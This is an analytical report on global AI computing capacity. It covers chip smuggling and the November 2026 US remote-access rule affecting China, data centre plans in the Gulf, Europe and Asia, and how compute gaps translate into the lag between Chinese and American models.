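A rough subtraction also suggests extensive smuggling. If China hosted about 4 million H100e in autumn 2026, legal imports account for less than 0.5 million. Chinese-designed chips account for 0.9 million from before 2026 and perhaps another 0.9 million from that year. That leaves about 1.8 million unaccounted for. This calculation does not independently confirm smuggling, because Epoch AI used customs records to estimate China's share of world capacity. Still, smuggled Nvidia chips may now provide as much computing capacity in China as all Chinese-designed chips.

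Most of these chips have no official support. Nvidia won't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Renting was the largest of the five sources at the end of 2025, at about 1 million H100e. Pilz and Khan project 670,000 B300e (1.7 million H100e), apparently for the end of 2026 or for 2027. Chinese companies could rent newer chips than the US would let them buy. No cap limited how much they rented, even of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

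American officials began closing this route in 2026. In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Chinese customers could still rent from foreign-owned data centres. By August, a US agency was studying how they did so, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia told overseas partners in early November that at least 51% of their customers had to be non-Chinese.

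BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, goes much further. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site will provide significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so Chinese companies would have to spread the capacity they were renting at the end of 2025 over about 1,350 unlinked sites to stay below the threshold.

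Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chip supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. US-headquartered companies are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the sales.

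Some access may survive the rule because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. ByteDance, one of the largest Chinese users of rented chips, runs apps that use these systems, so some of its capacity may qualify. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, but it was not yet law in early December.

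The rule seems to have affected the market within days. Rental prices for B300s fell in Asia, and data centres there looked for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks had paused loans for some projects, and that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. On 23 November the US government also added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

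Chips inside China were meanwhile becoming more expensive. Downing reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million even before the new rule. Effective controls would produce both the falling rents outside China and the rising prices inside it, although a few weeks of prices can't show whether the effect will last.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise American computing capacity in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. If American capacity is the same in both cases, rentals, smuggling and licensed H200s would supply about half of Chinese companies' capacity without these measures.

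### Do controls hold China back or speed up its self-reliance?

Supporters of strict controls argue that China can't replace the chips it loses. IFP expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply rather than displace Huawei's. The memory shortage supports this view, because if Huawei can't get enough HBM, additional orders won't let it make many more chips in the near term.

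CFR goes further and says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. CFR may have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production, but Huawei is far behind Nvidia on either set of estimates.

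Limited capital and a lack of chips both hold Chinese companies back, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Lifting the export controls would therefore close only part of the gap.

Opponents of export controls argue that they create a protected market for Huawei. *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), a RealClearMarkets opinion piece, claims that holding back Nvidia's chips "doesn't hurt Huawei. It only helps it." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American technology. He has a commercial interest, but the market has moved in the direction he describes. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 90% before the controls to 50% by May 2025. Huawei's output has nearly doubled in a year.

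The case against export controls is strongest for software. Nvidia's CUDA software gets much of its advantage from leading AI companies, which push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose problems. The controls force Chinese developers to do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, although Huawei's software is still years behind and Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can.

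Selling more American chips to China may not make it give up its own. In its 2017 AI plan, five years before the first broad export controls, the Chinese government identified hardware as a weakness. If Beijing did tell companies to hold off buying H200s that Washington had approved, it was willing to accept a shortage to protect Huawei's market. More American sales might still slow Huawei's software development, because Chinese companies would have less reason to put up with its software.

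The balance also depends on which controls the US keeps. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, but restrictions on EUV machines and HBM limit its ability to meet that demand. As long as both kinds remain, the controls probably deprive China of much more computing capacity than they help it create, at least until about 2028. The opponents' argument would be much stronger if Chinese memory makers came close to Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, because Huawei could then make millions more chips for a protected market.

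## Computing capacity in the Gulf, Europe and the rest of Asia

Countries other than the United States and China host about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity, or roughly 7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of September 2026. Europe probably has about 2 million of these, which leaves about 5 million for the Gulf, Japan, South Korea, India, Southeast Asia and everywhere else. Estimates for single countries are poor because governments and companies announce plans much more readily than they count running chips.

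| | Operating capacity | Announced capacity | Main owner | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No sound total; first 200 MW of the main campus built but still in testing | 5 GW campus | G42, with US partners | December 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | No sound total; some AMD chips running | Campuses of 6 GW and 1.5 GW, among others | Humain | September to November 2026 |
| EU | Most of Europe's 2 GW, which is 1.3 to 3 million H100e | Seven gigafactories, about 1.4 GW; all of Europe, 21 GW by 2031 | No breakdown; the five largest cloud providers are American | 2026 |
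| UK | Part of Europe's 2 GW | At least one site above 500 MW | – | 2026 |
| Japan | –; one public system has about 6,100 H100e | Sites of several hundred MW | – | August 2026 |
| South Korea | No major site publicly known | 3 GW and 1 GW | – | June 2026 |
| India | – | 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW | – | 2026 |
| Malaysia | – | Sites of several hundred MW | –; Oracle runs one large site | 2026 |

"Europe" includes the UK and Norway. A dash means that the works cited below give no figure, not that none exists.

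TRG Datacenters' ranking, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, can't supply the missing figures because it seems to count planned sites as working ones. It lists 23 million H100e for the UAE and 5.1 million for South Korea, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI site operating in South Korea in June 2026.

### The Gulf: energy and capital for American chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy, state money and governments that can overrule local opposition, but they need American chips and American permission to import them. In May 2025 the presidents of the US and the UAE attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt first phase in which the Emirati AI company G42 leads a group of US partners under an agreement between the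 two governments.

Nineteen months later, the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the campus, were nearly ready. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings and started commissioning, the testing before normal operation. In October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected start. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt site in Ajman.

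OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. The same number of chips on 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would come to 250,000 H100e, if a GB200 is about as fast as a B300 at 8 bits. That is about 0.5% of the likely world total at the end of 2026.

American licences limit how fast the rest can follow. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a deal under which the US would allow 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips to be imported each year. At Abilene's rate of about 2 kilowatts per chip, those chips would fill one gigawatt of capacity a year. Filling the whole campus would take five years, even if every imported chip went there.

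Energy is less of an obstacle to meeting the UAE's own computing needs than to its ambition to supply the world. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Running 5 gigawatts all year takes about 44 terawatt-hours, some 5% of the electricity the Gulf countries generated in 2023. The region could power several such campuses, but AI data centres worldwide are likely to need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

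After Iranian attacks on the Gulf in March 2026, planners began to redraw the campus as a network of smaller, protected sites, according to Reuters reporting described by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost. More sites need more power connections and more security, so the change would probably slow construction of the remaining 4.8 gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war would drop the UAE from first to sixth among ten countries ranked by returns to data centre owners.

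Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. State-backed Humain is serving customers with AMD chips, though Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) does not give the number of chips. Humain, AMD and Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and to reach up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that building has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. Humain has also chosen a contractor for the basic infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Some of these plans may overlap, so adding them up could count the same capacity twice.

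Humain is close to installing only a small fraction of these totals. A plan from October covers up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the first GPUs are due by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). An unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). About 60% of this capacity would therefore count as Saudi by location and probably by owner, but as American by use.

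Humain's borrowing shows the same gap between sites and chips. In November a state fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for GPUs covering about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. In *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. Saudi Arabia may also favour grid connections because it can build substations without an American chip licence. The chip loan would cover only part of the equipment for 25 megawatts, which would cost up to $1 billion at the price Nvidia's chief executive has given for large sites.

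### Europe: a small share and seven gigafactories

The Europe 2031 forecast estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. It lists every known or announced European AI data centre of at least 10 megawatts and expects them to reach about 2 gigawatts in total by the end of 2026. That would be enough power for 1.3 million H100e if the chips were as efficient as those in xAI's first Colossus, or 2.5 million if they were as efficient as Abilene's. Five percent of the expected world total would be 2.5 to 3 million H100e. The two estimates agree only if most European chips are recent, so Europe's share may have fallen below 5%.

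Little of this capacity is in large sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. That site had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, when 5% of the world total was about 1 million, so over half of Europe's capacity must have been in smaller or unreported sites. These are better suited to serving users than to training the largest models.

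The European Union's main plan for expanding computing capacity is a programme of "gigafactories", AI data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited companies to bid for seven of them (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). It is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The new sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's present network of 19 AI data centres.

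The programme has moved slowly. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that the first Nvidia chips arrived at Abilene. By the time bidding opened, Abilene had been running 100,000 chips, as many as one gigafactory would have, for about seven months. *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Andrei Stan, 2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for operation.

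The budget also looks too small. Divided equally, €30 billion gives each site about $4.9 billion. At the $43,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, 100,000 chips would cost $4.3 billion, leaving $0.6 billion for everything else, including buildings, cooling and power. Bidders will probably need much more private money than the Commission hopes for. The public money is uncertain too. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of the total is committed so far.

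If all seven sites opened with B300s, they would add about 1.8 million H100e, and newer chips would add more. The 1.8 million would nearly double Europe's present capacity but amount to little more than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2027 if sales keep growing 2.5× a year. At Abilene's power use, the seven sites would need 1.4 gigawatts, or 7% of the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for the continent by 2031. Most of Europe's growth therefore depends on commercial projects, and Europe 2031 forecasts that these will shift from the Nordic countries towards France. It also forecasts that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to just above 5% because other regions will grow faster.

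Europe 2031 also assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. That assumption is generous, because electricity in Europe can cost two or three times as much as in the US, and a project in Germany takes three and a half years.

### Asia: public purchases, large plans and hosting for others

Some Asian governments buy chips for their universities, agencies and smaller companies to use. Japan's ABCI 3.0, open to the public since January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s, equivalent to 6,128 H100e. The UAE's first 200 megawatts would hold about 40 times as much computing capacity. Singapore has committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training, which would buy fewer than 5,000 B300s even if all of it were spent on them.

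*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), the source of these examples, warns against treating public machines as a country's total computing capacity. Japan also has private clusters and cloud data centres, whose owners rarely publish complete inventories. A cloud company's announcement of a new "region" in a country does not show that the site contains many AI chips.

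South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but the country hosts few known AI chips. In January 2026, renting a chip of the H100's generation from Google or Amazon cost 23% more in South Korea. Prices in most of the other countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared were within 10% of each other. South Korea's higher prices suggest that demand exceeds local supply. Companies have announced sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, but an average project takes 40 months. Grid upgrades are often late, and one major transmission line is eight years behind schedule.

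India has 5 gigawatts of large announced projects and is trying to attract foreign companies with a twenty-year tax holiday. Its problem is also the time projects take. The British-founded company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to starting a 100-megawatt data centre there.

Malaysia has built computing capacity by hosting chips for foreign users, including Chinese companies that could not import them. This business grew quickly but depends on American rules. The licence rule of November 2026 largely exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, so American cloud companies can expand in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian ones can. Malaysia may therefore keep its data centres but own an even smaller share of the hardware in them.

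### What a country gains by hosting chips it doesn't own

A host country can tax the operator's profits, and this revenue could matter more if AI shifts income from workers to companies. But companies can build data centres elsewhere, so governments compete for them by waiving the tax. India's tax holiday could save the owner of one 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. If all 5 gigawatts of the announced projects qualified, India would forgo over $25 billion. The remaining local benefit is mostly construction work and some permanent jobs, because about 80% of the investment goes on imported equipment.

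A government can make a company with a data centre on its soil store data locally and work with domestic partners. It has much less influence over a company that serves its citizens from abroad. But controlling a data centre does not give a government control over the AI models that run there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that an AI system running in a local data centre falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it.

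A country that hosts AI chips has no automatic right to use them. The American customer that has booked 50 megawatts from Humain will presumably use that capacity even if Saudi companies are short of it. A government could reserve part of a site as a condition of approval. In a dispute with an AI model's developer, the reserved chips would be useful only if the country also had a model it could run by itself, such as one whose weights anyone can download.

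**Bargaining power.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a large host to a member of OPEC, the oil producers' group. They think even a single-digit percentage of world computing capacity would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that capacity off. The threat would be real in the short term, since chipmakers have sold everything they can produce, so customers could not quickly replace what they lost. But world capacity is growing about 2.6× a year, or 5% in about three weeks. A host that carried out the threat would soon matter less, and few companies would send it more chips.

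**Exposure to US rules.** The Gulf and Malaysia depend on US decisions about what they can import, and US rules now also affect whom they can serve. Egan points out that the export caps of January 2025, though withdrawn, showed other countries that the US was willing and able to control their access to computing. Hosting American chips makes a country less dependent on distant data centres but more dependent on the US government.

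A country may therefore have more leverage from another part of the supply chain. In a November 2026 comparison of company headquarters with production sites, Liu and Turobov divide that chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and count how many each country holds. Vietnam, for example, has four local activities, including chip assembly and testing.

These counts can't rank countries by power, because one small data centre counts the same as a hundred large ones and ASML's near-irreplaceable machines count as one element. South Korea's memory and the Netherlands' lithography machines are probably harder to replace than anything a new host of rented chips can offer. The counts are more useful for showing what governments overlook. In 117 policy documents, about a third of all references concern four elements, including state subsidies and the rules for hosting data, while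 a third of the elements are never mentioned.

### Building alone or pooling with allies

The argument for national computing capacity is that a country could lose access to foreign providers. A European Commission report warns that reliance on foreign cloud companies exposes data to other governments and threatens the continuity of services. The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American. A state cannot stockpile AI output as it can oil, so a hospital system or an army would suffer immediately if its provider cut it off.

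No country in the table can become fully self-sufficient. Even the gigafactories will use American chips, which depend on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch machines. If the US stopped sales, a European data centre could still run for several years on the chips it already owned, although its share of world capacity would shrink quickly.

Europe 2031 describes a more ambitious policy that raises Europe's share to 15% by 2031, which would take about 56 gigawatts instead of 21. At the roughly $45 billion per gigawatt that Anthropic's recent deal implies, the extra 35 gigawatts would cost about $1.6 trillion, or 46 times as much as the gigafactory programme. Companies would pay for most of it if they expected enough customers, but governments would have to provide land, power and fast permits on a scale that few European countries have managed.

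Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies pool their strengths. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has a cool climate and Australia has sun, while the US has the chip designers and the deepest capital markets. Members would approve each other's investments faster, agree on common rules for testing and tax, and perhaps give each other preferential access to chips. The US and India together generated about 6,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with China's 9,500, but adding the EU, Japan and other allies would put the group well ahead. Spreading data centres across many countries would also limit the damage from any one attack and reduce local opposition.

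This plan would reduce the American share of the world's computing capacity. Europe 2031 assumes that chip production limits the world total, so an extra chip in Europe means one fewer elsewhere. In its ambitious scenario, about 9 percentage points of Europe's gain come from the United States and 1.5 from China. American companies could still own many of the chips, and Washington might accept the smaller share if American sites didn't yet have the power to run them anyway.

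The difficulty for the allies is trust. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose network, which is easier to form than a treaty organisation but gives a member no enforceable claim on another's chips in a crisis. They suggest a more durable version of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given closer allies better access to chips. The US abandoned that rule within months. A data centre takes two years or more to build, so an ally would need promises that last much longer.

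Egan's proposal is more openly designed to preserve the American lead. The US and its closest allies would keep the largest training sites, and other partners would get computing capacity below that level. The US would also promote useful AI applications abroad, partly to make other countries less keen to build their own frontier data centres. Partners would get good services sooner and more cheaply than by building alone, but they would have to accept staying permanently behind the US. Some are pursuing alternatives, such as the French-Emirati AI data centre venture, which is worth over $30 billion and includes money from the Emirati fund MGX.

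For most middle-sized countries, a modest national reserve combined with allied capacity looks like better value than either extreme. Hospitals, public administration and the armed forces need far less computing than a whole economy, so a reserve could protect them for a small part of the cost of matching the US. The reserve would need chips that the country owns or can legally commandeer, and models it can run without a foreign developer. A foreign-owned data centre on its territory meets neither condition unless the government negotiated these terms before construction began.

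## How computing capacity becomes better AI models

Developers improve AI models partly by using more computation to train them. The leading American developers have about ten times the computing capacity of their Chinese rivals, which would put Chinese models about a year and a half behind if capacity alone mattered. In late 2026, the measured lag is mostly between three and seven months. Chinese developers probably stay this close mainly because they can use many of the same training methods as American developers.

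### The computation in a training run

Four numbers determine how much computation goes into a training run:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and achieves 40% utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit rating of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the run comes to:

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

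By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶. The example run is therefore about 17 times the size of GPT-4's and somewhat smaller than Grok 4's. Developers have probably completed larger runs since, but Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models (those whose weights stay private) from after early 2025. The newest sites allow larger runs. At 40% utilisation over 100 days, the 1.1 million H100e projected for Colossus 2 could supply 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Huawei's data centre in Horinger could supply about 2.8 × 10²⁶.

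In practice, a developer with a tenth of the chips has roughly a tenth of the training compute. It could train for ten times as long to make up the difference, but a 100-day run would then take almost three years, and the finished model would be out of date.

### How much of a country's capacity model builders have

Final training runs take only part of a developer's capacity. Researchers first test changes to the model's design and training data in many smaller experiments, and some large runs fail. Developers also use existing models to generate training data, such as worked solutions to problems, and they need chips to serve their users.

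In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity for inference and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, and the same seems to be true of other developers. If this pattern held in 2025, OpenAI used less than a quarter of its computing capacity to train the models it released.

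The table shows how much capacity the five best-equipped developers used for all purposes. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025, H100e | 90% range | Share of running capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 10% |
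| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 4% |

Developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch AI (2026) bases its estimates mostly on the developers' power capacity and spending. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use their chips for other things, such as choosing the posts and advertisements people see. The figures leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including those chips would add roughly 25% to the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic.

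The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of running capacity. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. If all five developers divided their chips as OpenAI did, their final training runs used at most about 1.5 million H100e, a tenth of the capacity hosted in the United States. A national total is therefore much larger than the capacity developers can use for one model.

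China's total also overstates the capacity of its model builders. Chinese companies together could use about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, but that figure includes the chips that run ByteDance's apps. Epoch AI's data on developers don't yet cover China, so the best available comparison is Pilz and Khan's estimate of a company-level lead of 10 to 1, with an interval from 6 to 18.

Developers' shares can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus, about 300,000 H100e, from a competitor. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's capacity and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production, and the supply of memory, electricity and money would directly limit the growth of training runs.

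### How far behind a tenfold gap should put China

The computation in the largest training runs has grown 4× to 5× a year, according to Epoch AI. At 5× a year, a tenfold gap equals the growth of about 17 months:

lag in years = log(10) ÷ log(5) = 1.43

At 4× a year, the lag would be 20 months. But the lag is only how long ago American developers had as much computation as Chinese developers have now. Methods have improved since then, so a Chinese developer today should be able to build a better model than an American developer built 17 months ago with the same computation.

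Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If developers in both countries share these gains immediately, the formula becomes:

lag in years = log(gap in compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

The next table applies it to Pilz and Khan's central estimate and to both ends of their interval, with compute growing 5× a year.

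| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag if the gap is 6× | Lag if the gap is 10× | Lag if the gap is 18× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 3× | 8 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 10× | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months |

Shared methods could therefore cut the expected lag for a tenfold gap from 17 months to between 7 and 10. These figures are rough, because changing some of the statistical assumptions behind the efficiency estimates can shift them by close to a factor of ten. The formula also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. If some methods work well only in very large runs, China gains less from them.

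### The measured lag

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. The comparison would overstate China's lag if a Chinese company kept a better model closed.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December 2026. On its own capability index, Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January.

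The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated it at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
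|---|---|
| Expected from a tenfold gap, no shared efficiency gains | 17 months |
| Expected from a tenfold gap, with shared efficiency gains | 7 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General ability, Raschka | 3 months |

The exact lag depends on the dates and the index used. Raschka's figure of 64 days counts to 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's service on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on another index at that point, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the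 same index. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, though a change in the index's tests could also have contributed to the wider gap.

Capacity is a poor predictor of which company has the best model. Anthropic used about a third less capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison in December 2026. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot could plausibly use, yet Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon may have used only a small part of its capacity for Ergo.

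### Why China is closer than its capacity suggests

**Shared methods.** Useful methods spread quickly between companies and countries. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, gives the example of Muon, an optimizer, which adjusts a model's weights during training. It came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Chinese developers then used it to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. A company that adopts a published method also avoids repeating the failed experiments behind it. This saving matters because experiments take most of the research capacity.

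**Training on rivals' outputs.** In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. If a Chinese company collects those answers from an American service, the American company's chips generate some of the Chinese company's training data. US officials, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distillation in 2026. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese companies released no major model for about two months, which many observers took as confirmation of the accusations.

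The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes this view because Moonshot released it after the new defences were in place. Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3's gains to its own changes to the model's architecture and optimizer. The timing is good evidence that Chinese progress does not depend entirely on distillation, but weaker evidence that distillation played no part, since Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier or found ways around the defences.

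**More efficient use of chips.** A company that spends less of its capacity on users has more left for research. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). It then planned to release the weights so that other companies could run the model on their own chips. The shortage therefore had a more visible effect on how many people Moonshot could serve than on the quality of the model. Nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips, so it is uncertain how much capacity this would free for research.

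**Benchmark limits.** Models can score well on public tests because their developers prepared for them or because the questions ended up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his views, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also finds closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, but he was surprised that closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have.

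A test with private tasks suggests that benchmark preparation is not the whole explanation. In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models plan AI experiments. Kimi K3 scored 0.45, close to the 0.47 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already in use in May, about two months before Kimi K3 appeared. The best American models scored well above both, and the margins of error are wide.

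**Unreleased American models.** Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. OpenAI, for example, has an internal model that predicts text better than any it has released. If American companies hold back their models four months longer than Chinese companies do, a measured lag of three months is really a lag of seven.

Shared methods seem to be the most important of these explanations, because they alone could reduce the expected lag to 7 to 10 months, which is close to the results in cybersecurity and on private benchmarks. Benchmark limits and unreleased models could explain most of the difference between that lag and the three to four months on general indexes. How much distillation contributes is the hardest to judge, because the companies that know most about it also have the strongest interest in the answer.

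### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Computing capacity would become more valuable if developers could use it to run AI systems that do research as well as to train models. In November 2026 OpenAI published data that some people interpret as evidence of this. The data show how well 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of the company's code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

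Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average, across a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction would score zero. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare models and agree on safety standards. Unlike a count of chips, log-perplexity also captures improvements in training methods.

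GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower scores are better, according to a summary of OpenAI's post in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would need five to six months to get from 0.76 into the range where it expects those abilities, compared with about three years at the old rate.

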